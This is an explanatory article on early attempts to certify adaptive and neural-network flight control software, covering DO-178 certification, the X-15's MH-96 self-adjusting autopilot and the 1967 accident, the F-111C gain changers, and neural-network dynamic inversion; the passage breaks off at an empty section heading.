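# Early attempts to certify adaptive and neural-network flight control software

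## What is adaptive flight control, and how is flight software approved?

Adaptive flight control uses software that changes its own settings in flight in response to how the aircraft is behaving, whereas an ordinary flight controller uses settings that engineers chose on the ground. Engineers hope this would keep an aircraft controllable after damage that nobody had planned for, such as a jammed rudder or a missing piece of wing. They have built adaptive controllers since the 1950s. NASA, the US Air Force and Boeing flew several, some with neural networks, and adaptive controllers entered service in guided bombs but not in airliners. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation authority, had certified none for civil airspace. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016),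 in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study by NASA and Honeywell engineers for the FAA, still found none in any commercial aircraft.

### Feedback on one axis

Pitch is the up-and-down movement of the nose. By pulling the stick, the pilot commands a pitch rate of, say, three degrees per second. A gyroscope measures the actual rate. The controller subtracts the measured rate from the commanded rate to get the error, then multiplies the error by a number called the gain to determine how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail. As the pitch rate approaches the commanded rate, the error and the correction shrink. This circuit from sensor to computer to elevator, and back through the aircraft's motion, is called a feedback loop.

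The right gain depends on how much force the elevator produces, which changes with speed and altitude. Aerodynamic force grows with air density and the square of the airspeed. Doubling the airspeed quadruples the force, and the air at 40,000 feet is only about a quarter as dense as at sea level.

A simplified calculation shows what this does to the loop. Leave out the natural damping of the aircraft. Let one degree of elevator produce a pitch acceleration *b*, and let the controller move the elevator by *k* times the error. The error then decays exponentially at the rate *bk*, and a larger *bk* means a quicker response. But sensors, computers and actuators all take time, and a correction that arrives late can push the nose the way it is already going. If the delays add up to a tenth of a second, the loop turns unstable once *bk* passes about 15.7, and each swing of the nose is then wider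 than the last. Suppose engineers choose *k* so that *bk* is 2 at low speed, and never change it:

| Airspeed | *bk* | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 7.9 | 79° |
| Twice as fast | 8 | 2.0 | 44° |
| Three times as fast | 18 | below 1 (unstable) | negative |

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could grow before oscillations stopped dying out. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, measured in degrees of one cycle of oscillation. Engineers keep both margins because their model of the aircraft is never exact. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides by Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, lists some everyday reasons for the mismatch: dents, paint, dirt on the surfaces and the way the load sits. The American airworthiness rules call for behaviour that a test pilot can demonstrate, such as short-period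 oscillations that are "heavily damped". Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the rules do not mention the margins.

### Scheduled gains and adaptive gains

The usual remedy for the problem in the table is gain scheduling. Engineers design a conventional controller, choose a set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and configuration, and store the sets in the flight computer, which looks up the right one as conditions change. Jacklin stresses that this is practical because the controller is an ordinary fixed one at any one flight condition, so engineers can check each set by simulation and flight test at the condition for which they chose it. But Rushby mentions as many as 30 schedules for one aircraft, each of which the manufacturer has to get certified, along with the blending between them.

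Some writers, including Jacklin, call gain scheduling a partial form of adaptation. Wilkinson and colleagues draw the distinction that matters for safety. A scheduled controller picks gains from a list that engineers finished before take-off, whereas an adaptive controller changes a parameter, measures how the aircraft's response changed, and then changes the parameter again.

Suppose half the elevator breaks off, so that *b* falls by half. Airspeed and altitude have not changed, so a gain schedule supplies the same *k* as before, and the aircraft responds at half the intended rate. There are two ways to adapt to this.

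In direct adaptation, the controller compares the aircraft with a reference model, a simple system whose response the aircraft is meant to copy. It uses the difference between the two, called the tracking error, to raise *k* or add a correction to the elevator command until the aircraft follows the model again. The controller never works out what *b* has become. In indirect adaptation, the software first estimates *b* from recorded elevator movements and the accelerations that followed, typically with running least-squares fitting, and then computes the gain from the estimate. In the example, it would find that *b* had halved and would then double *k*.

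An indirect controller learns from the aircraft's movement, and Jacklin notes that in steady flight its estimator ends up fitting sensor noise. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that with a direct controller, engineers may find no sensible limits for the changing parameters and no safe setting to fall back on. Both types have an adaptation gain, which sets how fast the controller changes itself for a given error. If the gain is high, the aircraft may lurch or oscillate while the controller adapts, and if it is low, the controller may still be adapting when the pilot needs to regain control.

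A neural network enters this picture as a flexible formula. In its simplest form the output is a weighted sum of functions of the sensor readings:

output = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*)

Here *x* stands for readings such as airspeed, angle of attack and pitch rate, the *f*s are fixed curves, often S-shaped, and the *w*s are the weights. Networks with several layers also have weights inside the curves. Training changes the weights until the output is close to what the designers want, such as a correction to the elevator command or an estimate of some characteristic of the aircraft. A pre-trained network keeps the weights that were set on the ground. Only an online-learning network, which continues to change its weights in flight, makes a controller adaptive.

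### What adaptation promises

With a fine enough grid, gain scheduling can handle virtually any set of conditions that engineers define in advance. But according to Jacklin, it can't cover every case of damage, because the possible degrees of surface failure and structural damage are infinite. An aircraft with ten control surfaces, each either healthy or stuck at one of ten angles, has about 26 billion possible combinations of surface states, even without structural damage such as a missing wingtip. An adaptive controller doesn't need a table of these combinations because it works from how the aircraft actually responds.

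Adjusting gains cannot restore control if a failed actuator leaves nothing on board that can move the nose. Rushby also has other doubts about using adaptive control to recover from failures and damage. Advocates often cite the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989, whose crew had lost all hydraulics and steered with engine thrust, and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 after its rudder swung hard over. Rushby argues that the better answer in both cases was a better aircraft. He also thinks it is almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, such as whether a part came off cleanly or is flapping, and without stated assumptions a certifier has little to check. He favors a more modest use, in which adaptation reduces the number of gain schedules and a conventional controller serves as a safeguard.

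Software with enough control to rescue a damaged aircraft can also make a healthy one unflyable if it malfunctions. Jacklin, an advocate of adaptive control, acknowledges this. It is the main risk a civil authority has to weigh.

### What a civil authority approves

Authorities such as the FAA certify flight software as part of an aircraft or engine, not separately (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance.

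The central regulation for the systems of large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, limits how often a failure may happen according to its severity. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. In the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" corresponds to an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

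The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. It therefore allowed at most one per ten million flight hours for all such faults together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them. These round figures gave a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition. The FAA adopted the limit in 1982 and still treats it as an aid to engineering judgement, so meeting it does not by itself show compliance.

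Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years for one aircraft. For hardware, engineers can calculate it by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation does not work for software, because two computers running the same program contain the same mistakes. Engineers cannot test every case either, and the FAA acknowledges that complex systems have too many states to test or even list. Authorities instead accept evidence of disciplined development, and they require more of it where failure would be worse.

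### DO-178

DO-178, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the accepted description of that discipline for software. RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, first issued it in 1982. The versions relevant to adaptive control are DO-178B (1992) and DO-178C (December 2011). The manufacturer's safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could cause. For each level, the table lists the FAA's probabilities and the number of objectives Rushby counts in DO-178B.

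| Worst failure condition | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none |

Primary flight control on an airliner is normally Level A. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, but it also requires the developer to meet more of the objectives "with independence", meaning that people outside the development team do the checking.

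Most of the objectives concern written requirements and the code and tests that follow from them. A requirement might, for example, limit the elevator to ten degrees when the aircraft is above 300 knots with the flaps up. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow this requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Testers derive the tests and their expected results from the requirement, not from the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In this example, three tests show that: one above 300 knots with the flaps up, one at a lower speed with the flaps up, and one above 300 knots with the flaps down.

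According to Rushby, this criterion has benefits beyond thorough testing. It forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests written from vague ones will not reach every branch of the code. It also reveals code that no test based on the requirements can reach, which matters because unexplained code might do something nobody intended.

He also raises a problem with the whole scheme. The regulation is written in terms of failure rates and DO-178 in terms of correctness, so it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. The best answer he knows of is that extra evidence makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults. Few people have worked on the question.

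In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance but does not require it. A manufacturer that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Jacklin observes that people in the industry generally treat the guidance as a requirement because nobody has defined the alternatives.

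The developer gives the authority a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which describes what the software does, its level and how the developer will meet each objective. Designated engineering representatives, who are engineers employed by the manufacturer and approved by the FAA, then do much of the checking. Rushby grants that this can look like a conflict of interest, but writes that the representatives may know the system better than an outsider could, and that there are more of them. Their judgement matters a great deal when the software is of a new kind. DO-178B contains no measure of whether a test plan is good enough, so the representative and the FAA decide, and according to Jacklin they have no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to guide them.

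### Verification, validation and clearance

The FAA uses "verification" for checking that a system meets its requirements, and "validation" for checking that the requirements are complete and correct. (Jacklin and some other software engineers use "validation" for testing the finished code against its requirements.) DO-178 deals mainly with verification. Engineers who follow it presume that the requirements they receive from earlier, system-level work are right. The larger risk lies in those requirements, because most software errors, according to Rushby, come from wrong requirements. When he wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight control software, working as its designers had specified, responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose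 down.

Experimental aircraft fly under a flight clearance, which allows one particular research aircraft to fly within set limits. The people who grant it can count on a trained test pilot, a short list of planned manoeuvres, and often a safety monitor, which is conventional software that disconnects the experimental controller when it exceeds those limits. Certification has to hold for every aircraft of the type, with ordinary crews and passengers, for as long as the type is in service. A few dozen successful research flights are therefore weak evidence that a controller would meet a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Jacklin similarly contrasts military operators, who may tolerate some failures of an adaptive controller over restricted airspace, with airlines, which may not tolerate them over a city.

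Civil approval also assumes, as Wilkinson and colleagues state explicitly, that people can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it goes into operation. Gain scheduling satisfies this assumption because every set of gains exists before flight, and engineers can test it on the ground. With an adaptive controller, they can still specify the response they want and check the code that does the adapting. But they cannot list the gains or weights that the code will produce, because these depend on the turbulence, sensor noise, pilot commands and damage that the aircraft has encountered since adaptation began. To predict how the controller will perform, engineers would need to know its learning history, which does not exist before take-off.

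## What did the self-adjusting autopilots of the 1950s and 1960s teach?

The first adaptive flight controllers were analogue electronics designed to keep the gain right without measuring airspeed or altitude. US Air Force studies in 1956 found this feasible in theory, and trial systems then flew on F-94 and F-101 fighters. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), those aircraft covered too narrow a range of flight conditions to test the idea fully. In June 1959 the Air Force therefore awarded a contract for a system to fly on the X-15.

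The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes from release to landing. The third X-15 had Honeywell's adaptive controller, the MH-96. The other two kept conventional controllers with fixed gains, so pilots could compare the two approaches.

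### Finding the gain by oscillation

When the pilot moved the stick, a circuit in the MH-96 called the reference model computed how the pitch rate of an ideal aircraft would respond. The model's pitch rate completed about 63 percent of any commanded change in half a second. The controller subtracted the measured pitch rate from the model's, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. With a high enough gain, the aircraft follows the model closely even if its own characteristics vary widely.

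The highest stable gain changes with speed and altitude, and the MH-96 located it by approaching it:

1. A filter picked out oscillations near one frequency, the one at which the mechanism driving the tail surfaces begins to oscillate when the gain is too high.
2. A second circuit converted the oscillation into a steady voltage proportional to its size.
3. The gain changer compared this voltage with a fixed reference.
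4. If the oscillation was smaller than the reference, motors raised the gain. If it was larger, they lowered it.

The simplified pitch loop shows why this made air data unnecessary. The loop becomes unstable when *bk*, the elevator's effectiveness times the gain, reaches about 15.7. A controller that stays at that limit keeps *k* at about 15.7/*b*. If the aircraft slows down and *b* falls to a quarter of its value, the controller raises *k* fourfold, so *bk*, which determines the response, stays the same. However, this leaves the loop with almost no gain margin in normal operation.

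The MH-96 set its gain only by the size of the oscillation, not by the error in tracking its reference model. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a NASA paper by Thompson and Welsh from January 1970, describes gain errors in both directions. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain some energy at the filter's frequency, so they pushed the gain below its proper value. This rarely mattered, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at the minimum gain. But a large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their voltage limits and hide the small oscillation. The gain then rose too high, and the oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them.

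### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights, reaching 354,200 feet. NASA recorded only two persistent failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians discovered eight other failed components. The controller had two parallel channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other adjusted to compensate. This kept the aircraft flying well, but it also meant that a pilot could lose a channel without knowing.

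For most of a flight, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally. The adaptive autopilot, the MH-96, held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, at about 0.5. With fixed gains, the ratio varied but stayed above 0.3 except in thin air, and pilots could not feel the difference.

The MH-96, a self-adjusting autopilot flown on the X-15, controlled the aircraft better in thin air than fixed gains did. As the aircraft fell back into the atmosphere, the MH-96's higher gain stopped most of the swinging before the air thickened. With fixed gains, the swinging often continued while deceleration built up rapidly, and a badly timed correction by the pilot could make it worse. In a NASA report, an X-15 pilot rated the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

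The programme also produced some early evidence on whether adaptation can cope with a changed aircraft. On a simulator, engineers altered the X-15's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. In flight, the controller coped with an experimental coating about half an inch thick on one side of the horizontal tail. Removing the lower rudder gave a more mixed result. Simulations showed that two of the controller's extra feedback paths now tended to destabilise the aircraft, so engineers disconnected them. They later flew with one reconnected and measured no effect. Because the gain changer could adjust only the gains, engineers still had to decide which measurements should drive which control surfaces.

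On two flights, the X-15 also briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA published a recording of one of them, in which the pilot had commanded a modest change in pitch along with some roll. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above the stable limit, and the tail surfaces were soon moving as fast as they could. Because the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, the pitch oscillation left no capacity for controlling roll.

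### The accident of 15 November 1967

Thompson and Welsh describe in detail the last flight of the third X-15, which Major Michael Adams was to take to 250,000 feet. About a minute after release, an electrical disturbance began, probably in an experiment mounted in a wing pod. It reached the MH-96, where it repeatedly drove the gains down and slowed their recovery.

Low gain would have done little harm lower in the atmosphere, but at high altitude the X-15 steered with small rockets that the MH-96 switched according to its own gain. High gain normally meant thin air, so the controller armed the rockets when the average gain reached 90 percent and disarmed them when it fell to 60 percent. By lowering the gain, the noise left the rockets disarmed for almost all of the flight above the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed this. The rockets also happened to rearm just before each planned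 manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when Adams tested it.

Shortly after the top of the climb, Adams began using a separate manual control for the rockets. He apparently misread his display and turned the nose away from the direction of flight. The automatic rockets would have resisted the turn if they had been armed. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways and entered a spin.

Some combination of Adams's control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability ended the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then the large commands and rapid rotation had hidden the oscillation signal, and every gain had risen to its maximum. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but it did not. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, or about one full cycle every 1.5 seconds. This kept the aircraft pitching and prevented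 effective control of pitch and roll. Adams could have lowered the gain by hand, but nothing in the cockpit indicated a fault, and the motion was violent. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

The joint NASA and Air Force accident board concluded that Adams had let the heading drift because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo. It also found that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to his workload.

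Thompson and Welsh concentrate on the controller. They consider adaptation only partly to blame for the loss, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But the gain changer was supposed to work despite such practical limits. They conclude that the system "functioned as designed", and that the design had not allowed for this combination of conditions and pilot response.

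That judgement limits what we can conclude from the MH-96's good reliability record. NASA's models predicted 200 hours between failures for the adaptive system, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain one. Such models count failed parts, but the final oscillation could occur without one. The system also flew for only about 13 hours, over 65 flights of 12 minutes each.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later re-examined the accident with better simulations. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* reproduced the aircraft's behaviour on the last flight with a nonlinear model of its motion and a detailed model of the MH-96. It then used later control theory to propose what they call a "provably correct" design. They also published a journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), amid new interest in hypersonic vehicles for launching small satellites. Their reconstruction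 supports the view that the gain changer contributed to the loss. The claim that a modern adaptive controller would have done better is inferred from simulation and depends on how well the model represents the aircraft. We also cannot tell from a simulation how Adams would have flown with a different controller.

Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on how several failures combined. In their analysis, electrical, flight control and instrument faults affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and poor cockpit interface design contributed. On this reading, a stability proof for the controller would have covered only part of the problem.

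### The F-111

Adaptive flight control reached production in a military aircraft, the F-111C, Australia's version of the General Dynamics strike aircraft, but never in an airliner. *Determination of the Pitch and Roll Gain Limits for the F-111C* (Poynton, 1987), a Royal Australian Air Force flight-test report, describes "self-adaptive gain changers" as part of the aircraft's normal equipment. They worked on the same principle as the MH-96, raising the gain until a slight oscillation appeared at the tail and keeping that oscillation too small for the pilot to notice.

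The Australians wanted to test the F-111C for flutter, a dangerous vibration of the structure in the airflow. The aircraft's response depended on the gain, so they needed to hold the gain at its worst value, and a self-adjusting gain would not stay there. They modified one aircraft so that the crew could set the gain by hand. First, though, they had to find out what gains the aircraft normally chose. The crew held each test condition for two minutes in calm air and noted the highest reading. These are some of the results at 3,000 feet:

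| Airspeed (knots) | Pitch gain (% on cockpit indicator) | Roll gain (% on cockpit indicator) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 100 |
| 350 | 80 | 100 |
| 450 | 53 | 87 |
| 550 | 33 | 60 |
| 625 | 25 | 50 |

Between 350 and 625 knots, the square of the airspeed grows about 3.2 times, and the pitch reading falls by the same factor. The match is only approximate because the readings needed a correction to give true gains, but it suggests that in steady flight the gain changer reached roughly the same gains a simple airspeed table could have supplied.

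However, the gains were less predictable than gains set from a table. Poynton found them between five and ten percent higher than General Dynamics had indicated, and the roll results were hard to repeat. Rapid stick movements drove the gains well below their steady values, so the same aircraft at the same speed and height could have different gains depending on how the pilot had just moved the stick.

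With the gain under manual control, the crew raised it in small steps and tapped the stick sharply after each one. At 400 knots and above, they could reach a pitch gain at which the oscillation from the tap no longer died away. They set the limits for the flutter trials ten percent below that gain. The test was simple to plan and repeat, and it was possible because the gain stayed where the crew set it.

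### Why stored gains won

By 1970 Thompson and Welsh were asking whether the operational aircraft then flying with adaptive controllers needed them. Fixed-gain controllers had given satisfactory handling on the X-15 beyond Mach 6. They wrote that if one gain was not enough, engineers could schedule it or provide several fixed settings. They advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler one.

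The X-15 had been a special case partly because of its air data. Its pilots used the ordinary pressure-based readings of airspeed and altitude only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet. Airliners always fly in air dense enough for such instruments, which can therefore provide the measurements for a gain schedule.

Digital computers made schedules easier to build. An analogue controller needs circuits or mechanisms to vary a gain with airspeed, whereas a digital one can look up stored numbers and interpolate between them. NASA's F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire aircraft, a converted Navy fighter, first flew in 1972 with a digital computer between the stick and the control surfaces. Digital computing also made more ambitious adaptation possible, and groups at Honeywell and MIT designed adaptive controllers for the F-8 during the 1970s. The MIT design was indirect. It compared the sensor readings with several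 models of the aircraft, each for a different flight condition, estimated how probable each model was, and used those probabilities to blend the corresponding control commands. But the F-8's main legacy was digital fly-by-wire, which later aircraft generally combined with scheduled gains.

Gain schedules were also easier to test because, as Jacklin points out, engineers can check stored gains one set at a time. With the MH-96, they would also have had to test the combinations of noise, pilot commands and aircraft motion that could push the gain away from its intended value. Unlike the MH-96, a schedule needs accurate aerodynamic data, but for an undamaged aircraft engineers can get that from wind tunnels and flight tests.

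## How does a neural network correct a flight controller, and did it work on the X-36?

If an aircraft loses part of a wing, its wind-tunnel data no longer describe it accurately, and controller gains computed from those data may be wrong at every speed. In the 1990s, Anthony Calise's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a controller that starts from an approximate model of the aircraft and learns the model's error in flight. *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks* (Calise and Rysdyk, 1998) describes how the controller combines a calculation called dynamic inversion with a neural network that learns online. Boeing flew a controller of this kind on the X-36, a small unmanned jet, in December 1998.

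### Working backwards from the acceleration

The controllers described so far multiply an error by a gain to get a deflection. Dynamic inversion starts from the acceleration the aircraft should have and calculates which deflection would produce it. In a simple model of roll,

roll acceleration = *b*₀*δ* − *dp*

where *δ* is the aileron deflection, *b*₀ is the acceleration each degree of aileron produces, *p* is the roll rate and *d* is the strength with which the air resists rolling. To obtain an acceleration *v*, the controller solves the equation for the deflection:

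*δ* = (*v* + *dp*) / *b*₀

A real aircraft needs three linked equations, for roll, pitch and yaw, and a matrix replaces *b*₀. With an accurate model for every speed and altitude, engineers would not need a separate set of gains for each. But errors in the model make the deflection inaccurate, and Calise and Rysdyk cite earlier work by two Boeing engineers, Brinker and Wise, showing that these errors can disrupt the method.

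The network is there to correct for those errors. On each pass, the controller goes through the following steps:

1. The pilot's command enters the reference model, which computes the angle, rate and acceleration that an ideal aircraft would have at that moment.
2. A conventional controller compares the measured angle and rate with the reference model's, and adds some acceleration to close the gap.
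3. The controller subtracts the network's output, which is an estimate of the inversion error. The result is *v*.
4. The inversion turns *v* into a deflection.
5. The aircraft accelerates, but not by exactly *v*, because the model is wrong. The difference is the inversion error.
6. Any part of the inversion error that the network failed to cancel produces a tracking error, and the tracking error changes the network's weights.

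Written as an equation, steps 1 to 3 are

*v* = *a* + *K*₁*e* + *K*₂*ė* − *u*

where *a* is the reference model's acceleration, *e* is the tracking error in angle, *ė* is the rate at which that error is changing, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are fixed gains, and *u* is the network's output.

Calise and Rysdyk tested the design in a simulation of the XV-15, an experimental aircraft with tilting rotors that can fly as a helicopter or an aeroplane. Their reference model for pitch came within 5 percent of a new angle in about 1.5 seconds, with little overshoot. They chose the fixed gains so that tracking errors would die out in half a second. This was faster than the reference model, but the correction had to be slower than the actuators so that the controller would not react to deflections that had not happened yet.

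### A roll example

Suppose that, with the damping term left out, each degree of aileron in the model produces a roll acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. The aircraft has one aileron on each wing, and each contributes half of that acceleration. One aileron jams in its neutral position, which reduces the true figure to 5, and nothing on board detects the jam.

The reference model specifies an acceleration of 20. The inversion gives 2 degrees of aileron, but the aircraft accelerates at only 10, so the inversion error is 10 − 20 = −10. Subtracting this error from the desired acceleration gives *v* = 30, for which the inversion commands 3 degrees. The aircraft now accelerates at 15, but the inversion's model predicted 30, so the error has grown to −15 even though the acceleration is closer to the desired value. The next *v* is therefore 35, which gives 3.5 degrees. The deflection then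 rises to 3.75 and 3.875 degrees, approaching the 4 degrees that produce an acceleration of 20.

This does not work for every kind of damage. Let *λ* be the true effectiveness divided by the modelled one, which is 0.5 in the example. When the controller calls for *v*, the aircraft delivers *λv*, so the inversion error is (*λ* − 1)*v*, and the next value is

*v*(next) = *a* + (1 − *λ*)*v*

The sequence stops changing at *v* = *a*/*λ*, and at that value the aircraft delivers exactly *a*. Each repetition multiplies the remaining distance to *a*/*λ* by 1 − *λ*. The distance shrinks only if 1 − *λ* lies between −1 and 1, so *λ* must lie between 0 and 2. In other words, the true effectiveness must be above zero and below twice the modelled value. The table shows what happens for a modelled effectiveness of 10 and a wanted acceleration of 20:

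| True effectiveness | Successive deflections (degrees) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | settles at 4 |
| 1 | 2, 3.8, 5.4, 6.9 | creeps towards 20 |
| 15 | 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 | settles at 1.33 after swinging to either side |
| 22 | 2, −0.4, 2.5, −1.0 | swings grow |
| −5 | 2, 5, 9.5, 16.3 | runs away in the wrong direction |

In the last row the surface's effect has reversed. A deflection of −4 degrees would produce exactly the right acceleration, but each correction moves the aileron further from it. The controller keeps adding aileron as the aircraft rolls further the wrong way. The conventional controller in step 2 fails in the same way, because its fixed gains are also based on positive aileron producing positive roll. Reversal happens on real aircraft when, at high speed, a deflected aileron twists a flexible wing so far that the aircraft rolls the opposite way.

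Smaller corrections can prevent the growing swings, the other failure in the table. Suppose the controller moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards the latest inversion error. Each repetition then multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.1*λ*, so the sequence converges for any *λ* between 0 and 20. However, halving the distance in the original example now takes about 14 repetitions instead of one. The lower limit on *λ* is still zero, so the method fails with a reversed surface whatever the step size.

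A surface can also jam away from neutral. If the failed aileron sticks at 3 degrees, it adds a constant roll acceleration of 15 degrees per second squared, and the working aileron has to supply only 5 more. Repeating the correction still halves the distance each time, and the working aileron settles at 1 degree. But an aileron can only move so far. If one sticks at 20 degrees, the other would have to move to −20 degrees to hold the wings level. If it can only reach −15, the aircraft keeps accelerating into a roll at 25 degrees per second squared, and nothing the network learns can prevent that.

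### What the network learns

The example used the measured acceleration to find the inversion error directly. In Calise and Rysdyk's design, the network learns from the tracking error instead. Subtracting the aircraft's actual acceleration from the reference model's gives

*ë* + *K*₂*ė* + *K*₁*e* = *u* − *ε*

where *ε* is the inversion error and *ë* is the acceleration of the tracking error. If the network's output *u* equals *ε*, the right-hand side is zero and the tracking error dies away. If it doesn't, the difference keeps pushing the aircraft off the reference response, and the resulting tracking error shows which way the network's output should move.

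The network is a sum of fixed functions with adjustable weights, as in the simplest form described earlier. Calise and Rysdyk built the functions from three groups of inputs. The first contains airspeed and its square, because aerodynamic force depends on them. The second contains the aircraft's motion and the accelerations *v* that the controller is calling for, and the third contains pitch and bank angle. Each group also includes a constant. Each function is the product of one member from each group, which gives several dozen functions in all. Engineers call this a sigma-pi network, after the mathematical symbols for sums and products.

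Each weight *wᵢ* changes according to the update law

rate of change of *wᵢ* = −*G* (*s fᵢ* + *μ*|*s*|*wᵢ*)

Here *fᵢ* is the function that the weight multiplies, *G* is the adaptation gain, *s* is a weighted sum of the tracking error and its rate of change, and *μ* is a small positive number. In the roll example, the aircraft lags behind the reference model, so *s* is positive. The weights on positive functions fall, the network's output becomes negative, and subtracting it raises *v*. The weights on functions that are large at the time change the most. Calise and Rysdyk prove that, under certain assumptions, this law keeps the tracking error and the weights within bounds.

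The controller can track a command perfectly even when the network's weights are wrong. Suppose the network has only two terms, *u* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*v*. In the example, the true inversion error is −0.5*v*, so the right weights are *w*₀ = 0 and *w*₁ = −0.5. But while the pilot holds one steady command, *v* settles at 40, and any pair of weights that gives *u* = −20 at that value produces perfect tracking, including *w*₀ = −20 and *w*₁ = 0.

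If the pilot commands an equal acceleration to the other side, the controller with the right weights deflects the aileron by −4 degrees and the aircraft accelerates at −20. With the other pair of weights, *v* is −20 + 20 = 0, so the aileron goes to neutral and the aircraft does not respond before further learning or feedback. Two identical aircraft with identical damage and software could therefore respond differently to the same stick movement, depending on what their pilots had done since the damage.

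To distinguish the two pairs, the network needs persistent excitation, meaning input varied enough to identify the true parameters. Pilots don't provide this in steady flight, and doing so would make passengers uncomfortable. The *μ* term in the update law is a partial remedy. It pulls the weights towards zero whenever there is a tracking error, which keeps them from drifting without limit but doesn't identify the correct weights.

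The design is also circular, because the network's output depends on *v* and *v* depends on the network's output. Calise and Rysdyk pass *v* through a function that flattens out at large values before it enters the network, which ensures that at least one consistent pair of values exists. It doesn't ensure that the corrections will reach that pair. In the reversed aileron example, a consistent solution existed at −4 degrees, but the corrections moved away from it.

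Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006) prepared a version of the design for a modified F-15. They report that a high adaptation gain can cause transients because the weights spike or change sign before they settle. They also found that a network with too few inputs cannot represent the error, while one with too many may not learn quickly enough to be useful.

Actuator lag can make the learning unstable. The roll example assumed that the aileron had finished moving before the controller measured the result. If the aileron is still moving, some of the missing acceleration is only late, but the network counts it as inversion error and adds a correction. In a simple simulation by Calise and Rysdyk, the original learning law worked with an actuator time constant of 0.01 seconds but became unstable at 0.03 seconds. (The time constant is the time an actuator takes to cover about 63 percent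 of a sudden command.) A modified law remained stable at 0.1 seconds. This sensitivity was a practical concern because the 1967 X-15 accident had shown the danger of combining a slow actuator with a high gain.

The simulation results were otherwise encouraging. Calise and Rysdyk based the XV-15 controller on a linear model of a single flight condition, helicopter flight at 30 knots, but it performed similarly in many others, including aeroplane flight at 35,000 feet. It also followed pitch commands more closely than the aircraft's existing controller, which used gains scheduled by speed and rotor angle. This is good evidence that a network can make up for a poor model of a healthy aircraft, at least when the simulation includes the important effects. Recovering from sudden damage is harder, because the error appears at once and the aircraft may go out of control before the weights have changed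 enough.

### RESTORE

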